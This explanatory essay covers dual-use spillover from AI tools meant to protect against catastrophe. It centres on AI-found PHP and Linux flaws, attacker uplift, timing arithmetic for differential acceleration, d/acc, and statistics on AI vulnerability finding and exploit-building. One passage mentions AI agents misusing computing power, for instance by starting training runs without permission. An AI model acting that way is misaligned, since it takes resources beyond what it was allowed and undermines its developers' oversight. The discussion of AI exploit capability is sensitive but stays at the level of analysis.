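# Dual-Use Spillover from AI Tools Built for Existential Security

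## What dual-use spillover means and which tools it concerns

Dual-use spillover is the harm that follows from building or sharing a defensive AI tool, either because the work speeds up the development of dangerous AI capabilities or because the tool helps attackers. The concern comes up most often with tools promoted as protection against catastrophe. These are AI systems that forecast events, find software flaws, carry out research, or advise people making major decisions.

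A program that finds a flaw in widely used software helps maintainers fix it, but also helps intruders exploit it. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported critical flaws in PHP (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The flaws could let a stranger run code on a web server. Calif had used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Some weeks later, Google's security team Wiz found the same flaws using models from OpenAI and Google (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

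The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, spent ten weeks preparing a fix in private, but details leaked just before the official release on 21 October. Around 19 October, rumours appeared on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its method at work, which kept circulating after Calif deleted it. Then, by the foundation's account, the software distributor Chainguard released the fix early, so attackers could study it while other users were still waiting. Attack attempts surged as the details leaked, according to Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*. But the leak cannot explain all of them, because Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the rumours.

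The damage so far looks smaller than people feared. By 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from about 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher's decoy servers, deliberately made easy to attack, had logged 35 successful break-ins. Nobody had confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation.

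### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break in. Years can pass between the discovery of a vulnerability and the first exploit for it. PHP's maintainers had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024, but at that time nobody had shown that an outsider could use it to run code, and every available fix risked breaking or slowing down other people's software. Work on the repair stalled and restarted for months.

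A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker or has no patch yet. Attackers sometimes learn of one before defenders do. In July 2025 Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, had found a critical vulnerability in the database software SQLite that only attackers knew about. Google's analysts had seen signs that an attack was close, and finding the flaw let the company prevent it.

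A *patch* is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. PHP's patches cover only version 8.2 and later. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

### Existential security and four kinds of tool

*Existential security* is a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. The phrase comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which also counts a permanent dystopia among the outcomes to avoid. "Stays low" is the demanding half of the definition, and *What is existential security*, a commentary on the book, repeats Ord's arithmetic for it. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. Suppose instead that the risk fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on.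 The chance of surviving every century would then be

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%.

Existential security depends on keeping the total risk over all time low. A tool that lowers the risk this decade but brings forward a worse danger could raise that total, so spillover is a problem for existential security as well as for computer security.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an agenda from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the case for a wide range of protective applications. Four kinds of tool have drawn most of the worry about spillover:

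- *Forecasting systems* estimate how likely future events are, and they promise early warning, so that people can prepare for a new technology or a crisis before it arrives.
- *Automated vulnerability discovery* uses AI to search software for flaws, and it promises that maintainers will close holes before intruders find them, including intruders who want to steal powerful AI models.
- *Research automation* means AI systems that carry out research steps such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results, and it promises that work on AI safety could keep pace with increasingly capable AI.
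- An *AI adviser* is an AI system that helps a person or institution understand a situation and choose a plan, and it promises fewer catastrophic decisions when events move fast.

"Dual-use" means that the same thing can be used to protect or to harm. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) define offensive applications as AI systems designed *or used* to attack, and defensive ones as systems designed or used to protect. By that definition, a vulnerability finder can switch from defensive to offensive without any change to its code. Corsi and colleagues allow for some exceptions, but they attribute the difference mostly to how people develop, deploy and control a system.

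### The two routes

*Capability spillover* is the part of the spillover that makes dangerous AI capabilities arrive sooner. It can happen without any misuse. Suppose a company builds an automated researcher to work on AI safety. The system has to write code, run training experiments and tell good results from bad ones, and most of that skill is equally useful for making AI more powerful. Even if the company kept the system secure and used it only as planned, the methods it developed along the way could still speed up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

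The size of this effect depends heavily on the tool. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) accept that automating research in one area may help to automate it in others. But they expect automated negotiation tools to have a very small net effect on AI progress, because such tools are peripheral to it. These tools could speed up progress only by adding to general excitement and investment, and could also slow it slightly by drawing talented people away from other AI work. This estimate is a judgement not based on measurement, but the reasoning seems sound for tools with little connection to AI research.

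*Attacker uplift* is the extra success, speed or scale that a hostile user gains from a tool, compared with what they could do without it. It therefore depends on what the user could already do. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. The search took six hours. Otto reported the flaw, but a beginner with worse intentions could have had the same help. A professional intruder, who could already find such flaws, might gain only some speed.

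The PHP case shows how hard the comparison is in practice. Whoever made the attempts on 17 October may have heard something privately or found the flaws alone. If they found them alone, the defenders' audit did not contribute to the attempts. Hints are also more useful than they used to be. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a software developer's account of using AI agents to find a flaw before its patch was public, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about. If that works generally, a rumour is enough to give uplift to anyone with a capable agent, and a rumour may well start during ten weeks of quiet repair.

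However, some evidence suggests that attackers rarely use the flaws that defenders find with AI. The security company VulnCheck examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use a restricted model to secure their software. Of these, 126 had become public vulnerability records, and attackers had used one. The figures cover the first half of 2026, before the PHP affair, and count only flaws publicly credited to AI. Attackers have no reason to announce the flaws they find with AI, so the low rate is weak evidence about how they use the same tools, even though it is good evidence that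 they rarely exploit defenders' discoveries.

A tool can have either kind of spillover without the other. The locked-away safety researcher gives outside attackers nothing and may still speed up AI. For the reverse, take the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. A researcher at the security firm Theori found it with an AI tool and reported it in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. The firm disclosed it on 29 April and published a working exploit so that defenders could test their own systems. That exploit taught nobody anything about building AI, so its capability spillover was nil, but an intruder could run it too. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability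 Affecting Linux* (2026) records. (Whether those attackers used Theori's program or wrote their own is a separate matter, and the listing does not settle it.)

Negotiation tools also spill over mainly by one route. They barely affect AI progress, but Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. If it is strong enough, it can spill over by both routes, because attackers can run and modify it and rival developers can build on it.

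### What spillover is not

Sometimes a defensive tool fails, as when a forecasting system misses a war or a scanner overlooks a security flaw. The 2024 audit of PHP had much the same result, because one of the flaws was found but not repaired. Websites stayed exposed, but attackers gained nothing new. Such failures deprive people of protection they had hoped for, which is a reason to build better tools but little evidence about whether building them is dangerous.

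A tool can also do damage through its own mistakes, as when an AI adviser recommends a disastrous plan to a well-meaning government. Spillover, however, can come from a tool that works perfectly. A vulnerability finder in the wrong hands does more harm the better it works. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a short paper on AI systems that help to build AI, addresses both problems. To guard against misbehaviour, it recommends that leading developers detect AI agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting training runs without permission. It also recommends that developers quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from capabilities that AI-accelerated research produces. Those capabilities could come from agents that did exactly what their developers wanted.

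Spillover is hardest to distinguish from ordinary product work that carries a safety label. A company can call a general coding model a defensive tool because defenders do use it. If the company would have built and sold the model anyway, neither the model's existence nor the resulting speed-up in AI is an effect of the defensive project. The PHP audit is close to this case. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch internet-scale flaws before criminals do. Calif was more reserved. It had used only generally available models and no special tooling, and it thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. On that account, the audit needed no new AI, and its capability spillover was probably close to zero. It also follows that an attacker who knew PHP as well as Calif did could have bought access to the same models and made the same search.

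### Leads, safeguards and the defensive agendas

*Differential acceleration* means speeding up protective technology more than the dangerous technology it protects against. The *defensive lead* is the time between a defence coming into use and the matching attack becoming available, and it is negative if the attack comes first. The lead was minus four days if the first attempts against PHP count as the attack. But an attempt is not a working exploit, and reports of confirmed break-ins on decoy servers appeared only on 26 October. Counting from those reports would give a website that updated on the day of release a lead of about five days, while a website that never updates has no lead.

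Developers have tried two main ways to reduce the spillover while keeping the protection. *Selective access*, sometimes called differential access, gives vetted defenders earlier or fuller access to a powerful tool than others get. *Restricted deployment* limits what a tool will do, or the form in which it is released, for all users. Corsi and colleagues point out that restricting access also slows the spread of defensive uses. After publishing an open-weight model, a developer can no longer enforce either kind of limit on the copies.

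The agendas behind these tools are recent, but the broader idea of differential technological development is older. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in November 2023. Google introduced Big Sleep in November 2024. Forethought published its agenda in March 2025, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* followed in April. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. By October 2026, OpenAI had Patch the Planet, which funded the PHP audit, and Daybreak, a cyber-defence programme for which it had committed $1 billion in subsidised access.

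## When a defensive tool is worth its spillover

The people who wrote these agendas knew that protective tools can spill over, and they recommended building them all the same. Their case for differential acceleration comes down to four premises:

1. Some technologies lower the risks that other technologies create.
2. A deliberate effort can change when a technology arrives.
3. A small change in timing can be enough to put a defence ahead of the attack it answers.
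4. The spillover from the effort costs less than the earlier defence is worth.

The older idea behind this case has two halves in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version from 2019, which *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes: retard dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast it as advice for research funders and regulators. Their model was the push for low-emission energy. They wrote that the approach demands an ability to foresee what a technology will do and an ability to change when it arrives, and they found that both are "sometimes viable". They offered it as one lens among several, not as a replacement for ordinary governance. (The journal version appeared under a new name, as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).)

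In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) added the political condition that defences should not depend on giving more power to a central authority. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomed the essay for combining ideas that people often think are in tension. Forethought then applied the accelerating half of Bostrom's strategy to AI applications.

### Telling protective technology from dangerous technology

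In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a summary of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues divide risk-reducing technologies by how they work. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies reduce its harm without changing it, and substitutes give similar benefits at less risk. Under this scheme, research that makes AI systems reliably pursue what people intend would produce safety technology. A vulnerability finder is defensive because it reduces what attackers can exploit without changing their tools.

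Buterin's favourite examples of defensive technologies are hard to turn against anyone: indoor air filters, vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions, and equipment that lets a town manage without long supply chains. He admits that the line between defensive and offensive technologies is unclear, and that a technology may play different roles at different times, but he still thinks the principle of favouring defensive ones is worth keeping. That seems right for air filters. But many of the AI tools are close to the line, and the principle gives little guidance on them until someone has estimated their spillover.

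Foresight can also fail badly. In *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that builds on the joint paper, Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim expected the machine gun to make war impossible. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to keep it secret. American engineers translated his book on the subject and used it for the stealth bomber.

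Sandberg argues that foresight is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with the energy of a nuclear reaction, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. AI models are among the most general-purpose technologies, but a particular application can still be narrow. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA has one direct effect, while an automated researcher can have effects in any field it can research. So the premise that some tools lower risk is reliable for narrow applications but much less reliable for research automation.

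*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises a different doubt, about Buterin's hope for defences that small groups can run for themselves. A large group can build everything a small group can, and more. Households can use solar panels, for example, but only large organisations can manufacture them. This weakens the case for decentralisation in d/acc more than the case for defence, since a household with a panel still copes better with a power cut.

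### How far an effort can move a date

Buterin argues that protective technology requires deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate attracted engineers, companies and public money. In his view, profit alone would not have led to either result.

Solar power also shows how an early push can go on working. Sandberg notes that the price of a panel falls by about 20% each time the total volume ever shipped doubles. After ten doublings the price is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what it was at the start. Cheaper panels sell better, which brings the next doubling sooner. (The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more, but Sandberg thinks they make bad examples, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's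 budget.)

Forethought's claims about AI are more modest. It finds it hard to imagine moving a key application forward by decades. For the most obviously profitable applications the room may be only weeks or months, because companies are already racing to build them. For applications that few customers pay for, or that are hard to envisage, it may be many months or even years. Forethought offers these ranges as judgements and has no measurements behind them. It suggests several ways to gain the time:

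- collect specialised data, and define ways of grading an AI system's performance on the task;
- build scaffolding, meaning software around a model that helps it do a particular job;
- persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on protective uses;
- remove obstacles to adoption, such as poor interfaces or a lack of trust.

*Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* develops the point about computing power and argues that AI developers should dedicate a significant share of their AI systems' labour to defensive work.

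These methods probably differ considerably in their spillover. Forethought observes that good metrics speed up the development of systems that do well on them, mainly by allowing rapid automated learning. A public benchmark for research ability would therefore give every AI company something to train against, whereas a better interface for a treaty-monitoring system would help almost no one build stronger AI. Someone worried about capability spillover therefore has a reason to start by reducing obstacles to adoption.

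Adoption also matters because an invention protects nobody until people use it. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, and their introduction lagged for years. Sandberg adds that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

Developers cannot build some defensive tools until the AI capabilities those tools depend on exist, and attackers may want the same capabilities. An automated safety researcher needs a model that can do research, and a vulnerability finder needs one that understands code. The most developers can do is have the data, software and willing users ready when a good enough model appears, which is mostly what Forethought's proposals aim to do.

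### What a change of order is worth

Buterin's success stories offer little comfort for existential security because the repair came after the damage. Buterin writes that one version of civilisation's technology causes a problem and, with enough effort, the next version fixes it. London, for example, got cleaner air after the Great Smog of 1952. But if the first version kills everyone, nobody is left to build the next, so defences against the worst dangers have to be in use before the attack is possible. This is why Forethought puts so much weight on small speed-ups, which might "flip the ordering" so that a risk-reducing capability arrives before the dangerous one it counters.

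Suppose a defence is due in month 18 and the matching attack in month 15. The defensive lead is 15 − 18 = −3 months, so for three months attackers face no defence. A team then builds a tool that brings the defence forward to month 10 and, through spillover, the attack forward to month 12. The lead becomes 12 − 10 = +2 months.

If a defensive tool brought an attack forward by three months because it sped up AI in general, other dangerous capabilities have probably come sooner too, and everyone preparing for them has three months less. The loss is much smaller if the tool only helped one group of attackers with one kind of attack.

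Suppose the spillover is worse and the attack arrives in month 8. The lead is then 8 − 10 = −2 months, which is better than −3. But a better lead is not enough reason to approve the tool, because the attack comes seven months sooner and the defenders are still not ready for it.

To compare such cases, let *u* be the harm from one month in which the attack exists and the defence does not, and let *p* be the harm from losing one month of preparation for everything else. The tool is worth building if

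*u* × (undefended months avoided) > *p* × (months of preparation lost).

The table keeps the defence at month 10 and varies only the attack.

| Attack arrives in month | Defensive lead in months | Undefended months avoided | Months of preparation lost | Tool is worth building if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +5 | 3 | 0 | *u* is above zero |
| 12 | +2 | 3 | 3 | *u* > *p* |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | *u* > 1.7*p* |
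| 9 | −1 | 2 | 6 | *u* > 3*p* |
| 8 | −2 | 1 | 7 | *u* > 7*p* |
| 7 | −3 | 0 | 8 | never |

The conclusion changes quickly once the lead turns negative. Between month 10 and month 8, the spillover grows by only two months, but the required value of *u* roughly quadruples.

The calculation oversimplifies in at least two ways. It counts all positive leads equally, although a longer lead would let more people install the defence. It also treats every month of preparation as equally valuable, whereas Buterin thinks that a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. If he is even roughly right, *p* depends mostly on whether people would have used the time.

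Nobody knows in advance when the attack and the defence will arrive, either. Suppose that without the tool, the defence's lead over the attack is equally likely to be anything from −24 to +24 months. The tool that brought the defence forward by eight months and the attack by three adds five months to that lead. It reverses the order only if the lead would have been between −5 and 0 months, which has a 5/48 chance, or about 10%. If the defence would have been further behind, the tool shortens the undefended period by five months. That still has some value, as Sandbrink and colleagues think their approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. In half of all cases, the defence would have come first without the tool. In every case, the tool leaves three fewer months to prepare for the attack.

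A small change in timing can reverse the order in which an attack and its defence arrive, but usually it won't. Builders improve their odds if they can identify which attack is close and which defence is only slightly behind it, but Sandberg found that kind of foresight unreliable for general-purpose technologies.

### Comparing the gain with the spillover

In an appendix to Forethought's agenda, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider the worry that speeding up an AI application might speed up AI as a whole. They distinguish tools at the periphery of AI progress from tools near its core. They expect peripheral tools, such as automated negotiation, to have little effect on AI progress, so they think the decision to speed one up should depend on the good it does.

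For tools near the core, such as research automation, they propose weighing two quantities:

- the expected benefit of having the application earlier;
- the expected amount by which "background variables" would be in better shape if the application were left alone and advanced AI came later as a result.

They do not list the background variables, but the state of safety research, the law and public understanding are natural candidates. This is the same comparison as between *u* and *p*, without the numbers. They give no general verdict, because people disagree about how bad it would be for advanced AI to come sooner. But they say that on any particular view, the benefits will probably outweigh the harms in some circumstances. They also expect going without protective applications to become more harmful as AI applications drive more of what matters in the world.

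The claim about "some circumstances" is weak, because a person could accept it and still refuse to fund automated safety research today on the grounds that the right circumstances have not arrived. The appendix gives a way to think about the decision, but the decision depends on evidence about how much an automated researcher helps safety compared with everything else.

The comparison also omits attacker uplift, because both of its quantities concern timing. Forethought does discuss misuse in its main paper, warning that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them. The timeline comparison therefore leaves out the most likely harm from a negotiation tool.

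Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also consider promoting safer ways of building AI instead of particular applications. Their example is agents made from a language model and surrounding software, which are more transparent than agents trained end to end. The benefit could last if later developers build on the safer design. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt caution that advancing a design may affect overall AI progress more than advancing an application does, so this option could offer both more protection and more spillover.

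### If someone would build the tool anyway

A developer accused of spillover can reply that the market would have built the tool anyway. This is often plausible, but it is a weaker defense than it seems, because the tool's benefits would then have come anyway too.

The tool discussed earlier gains five months of lead and loses three months of preparation. If there is a 70% chance that some company would have built the same tool on the same schedule, the project is responsible, on average, for only 30% of each effect, or 1.5 months of lead and 0.9 months of lost preparation. The ratio of gain to loss stays the same. A team therefore can't consistently tell critics that the tool would have existed anyway while telling funders that it depends on their team.

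The reply does change the verdict when one side, attack or defence, depends more on this particular project than the other does. Suppose that general commercial progress will bring the attack in month 12 whatever the team does, and that nobody else will have the defence ready before month 18. Without the project, the lead would be −6. With it, the lead is +2, and no preparation is lost. This is the best case for a defensive project, and it requires a defence that the market neglects and an AI capability that the market already supplies.

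A team's work can also speed up the attack more than the defence. If a company would have had the defence ready in month 10 anyway, and the team only publishes a method that brings the attack forward from month 15 to month 12, the lead falls from +5 to +2. Or suppose a company would have built the same tool two months later, with the defence in month 12 and the attack in month 14. The lead would have been +2 with or without the team, so the team has only made both arrive sooner, leaving everyone two months less before the attack.

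Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss several reasons why a defensive tool may bring less benefit than expected. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A charitable project may displace work that companies would otherwise have done, so that progress returns to its earlier path once the extra money stops. Automation may soon make the same work very easy. The tool may also become obsolete, and they give the example of older translation programs, which deep learning replaced.

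They do not think these problems are fatal. The market may take a year or two to adjust, and a temporary gain can be enough if it comes at a critical moment. They advise choosing applications that the market rewards poorly, or work that will be slow to automate because it needs human input or experiments on biological timescales. They prefer general assets, such as good datasets, to software tuned for one model.

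Favouring neglected projects is a good way to increase benefits, but it has a mixed effect on how much blame a project bears for spillover. A neglected application with narrow uses adds little new spillover. If a neglected method turns out to have general uses, the project bears more of the blame, because the method would not exist without it. Research automation for safety could fall into either category. Companies have a strong commercial incentive to automate AI research, which suggests that much of the spillover would happen anyway, but also that they will build many of the tools safety researchers need without encouragement.

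### Slowing the danger instead

Bostrom's strategy included slowing down dangerous technologies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to keep this as part of the effort, but they consider it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective applications. They argue that delay is adversarial because many people are earnestly trying to advance technologies whose delay has real downsides, whereas almost everyone can support a useful protective tool. Delay is also harder to bring about. If one investor backs away from a risky project, another can step in, while a team that wants to build something can just start.

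Sandberg makes a similar point with the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the actor with the rosiest view of it decides for everyone. Suppose that twenty well-meaning groups consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If a project is beneficial, the curse becomes a blessing, because only one funder needs to recognise its value. But a team does not know beforehand whether its project is beneficial. If it has underestimated the spillover from its defensive tool, the freedom to build the tool is the curse again. This particularly weakens Forethought's argument for research automation, where the spillover is large and people disagree about its size.

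The history of bans gives some support to both sides. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when the technology can be developed cheaply and in secret, the incentives are strong and many parties are involved. No ban in the survey was completely effective. Frontier AI has some features that favour a ban and others that work against it, since training the largest models takes huge data centres but many people want the results.

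The objection that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They said that people could build all these defences if strong AI were half a century away, but that if AI will reach a human level in three years and far exceed it three years later, speeding up good technologies will not be enough and someone must slow the harmful ones. *d/acc* (2025), Buterin's follow-up essay, responds with two proposals, one of which is legal liability for users, deployers and developers of AI, and possibly for the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks while causing a catastrophe. Making equipment owners liable would discourage carelessness and also speed up defence, because everyone who runs a server would have a reason to secure it.

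The other proposal is a reserve power to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies signed an approval every week, and they could not approve one machine without approving all of them. Buterin regards both proposals as stopgaps. A laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, so a delay helps only if people use it to build defences. Buterin still rejects slowing down as a complete strategy, because delay has serious drawbacks and whoever cheats most gets ahead.

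Some critics go further and reject the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. *What if we just didn't build AGI* objects to treating AGI as inevitable. On this view, people who repeat that "the market would build it anyway" help to make it true. Buterin's informal polls suggest that the wish for delay extends beyond specialists. In all nine, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting a single group monopolise it, although the polls were small and the respondents were whoever happened to see them.

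*AI pause will likely backfire* makes the opposing case that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on outdated models, could make a sudden leap by one or a few AI systems more likely, and could push research underground or into countries with looser rules. These arguments against halting AI development in general do not show that any particular defensive tool deserves support, because a funder can decline to pay for an automated researcher without pausing AI development. The point about outdated models also needs careful handling, because it could justify almost any advance in AI as helpful to safety.

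*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that nobody can weigh the very distant effects of speeding AI up. It says claims about billions of years are not credible when experts on housing policy disagree about what a measure will do over twenty or thirty. Differential acceleration relies instead on a forecast of which of two technologies will arrive first over the next few years, so the objection does not seriously weaken the case for it. A catastrophe in that period would be terrible for people who are alive now. The forecast may still be wrong, but people can check forecasts of this kind.

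People who want AI to slow down can also want some AI tools sooner. Forethought hopes that automated negotiation will help companies and countries find alternatives to racing, and that automated verification will let them trust an agreement to develop AI more slowly. Someone who favours a pause could, without contradiction, fund both of these and refuse to fund research automation.

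## How automated vulnerability discovery serves both repair and attack

A vulnerability finder has the most direct spillover of the four kinds of tool, because an attacker can use its output unchanged. Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on how fast defenders can write patches and get them onto people's machines, and how fast attackers can learn of the same vulnerabilities and build exploits.

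### From discovery to an installed patch

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on the programme of that name, describes the work that follows. After a model flags code that looks unsafe, someone has to reproduce the problem, rate its severity, check that no fix already exists and report it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers then design and release a patch, which users must install.

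Once an attacker has confirmed that a flaw is real, they need only a working exploit and a target, while a defender still needs help from maintainers, distributors and users to repair it. Attackers who missed the flaw can also learn of it later from the defenders' work.

| Stage | What defenders do | How attackers can benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Flag code that looks unsafe | Run a similar tool on the same code |
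| Confirmation | Reproduce the flaw and rate it | Get hold of the proof, if it leaks |
| Disclosure | Report privately to the maintainers | Hear a rumour, or wait for a deadline to pass without a patch |
| Patch | Write and release the repair | Study the repair to learn what was wrong |
| Installation | Update every affected system | Attack systems that nobody has updated |

Open-source developers usually repair a flaw in the version they are working on and then copy the repair into the older versions that people actually run. Sometimes they forget the second step, so the repair is public but users of the released version do not have it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a researcher's search for such cases. Bressers notes that this kind of search used to be very hard and is now very easy. It is presumably just as easy for an intruder.

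Even when a fix is released promptly, the slowest stage of repair is still to come. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source software security, concludes that fixes are only the beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Claude Mythos Preview is the restricted model behind Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the model and assesses its ability to find flaws separately from its ability to build exploits.

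Exploit-building helps attackers more than defenders because attackers need a working exploit, while a maintainer can often repair a flaw from a good description alone. As long as flaws are easy to find but exploits take a rare expert to build, most flaws that defenders are slow to patch will never come to the attention of anyone able to exploit them. Tools that make exploits easy to build remove that protection.

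Exploits are still useful to defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier tools. Exploits also help defenders rank flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two of the companies that tested the model, found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and this showed them which minor flaws to repair first. When people cannot check everything a model flags, better ranking may help them more than a longer list.

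There is good evidence of a jump in AI's ability to build exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The early comparisons that put the two models level used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps.

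The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This rise may reflect spending as well as better models. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, other companies were also spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security startup AISLE reports that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic chose to showcase. In curl, a data-transfer library that people had already searched with several AI tools, Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms.

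Benchmarks do not settle the matter, because the best models had nearly maxed out every one Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites the CyberGym test, on which models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But in CyberGym the model gets a description of a past flaw and has to make the program crash, which is closer to confirming a flaw than to searching for one.

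If Epoch AI is right, attackers without Mythos Preview are limited more by their tools for building exploits than by their tools for finding vulnerabilities. They can already search for vulnerabilities with models that anyone can buy. Exploit-building has also advanced since the review. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five multi-step attacks that an unreleased research model built against widely used browsers and operating systems. The attacks required little or no action from the victim.

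### How many flaws get repaired

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scans found many more suspected vulnerabilities than have been fixed.

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, from those rated high or critical | 1,752 |
| Valid, from those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
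| High or critical in the checkers' view too | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, from those reported | 75 (14%) |

Not every row of the table is a subset of the one above it, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a human to check them. Anthropic had sent these maintainers 1,129 unchecked reports, 175 of which the model rated high or critical. The 530 seem to include those 175. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

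Anthropic expected 62.4% of the 6,202 candidate flaws, or nearly 3,900, to be real and of high or critical severity. That estimate holds only if the candidates already checked resemble the rest. If the checkers began with the most convincing cases, the true number is lower.

Anthropic gives three explanations for the count of only 75 patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had before publication. Some had repaired flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and a few had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but because so few had been patched, that average presumably leaves out the slowest cases.

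Defenders who own the code they are searching do much better. They can order their engineers to install a repair, whereas an outsider who reports a bug can only ask for one. Companies using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. By late November, Anthropic had repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). "Issues" may be broader than vulnerabilities, but the contrast with volunteer projects is still large.

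Later counts for open-source software show discovery moving further ahead of repair. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports 37,966 suspected flaws as of 2 November. People had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The number of confirmed flaws had risen by 1,433 in about ten weeks, from 4,576 in late August, while the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger had risen by 15, from 202 to 217.

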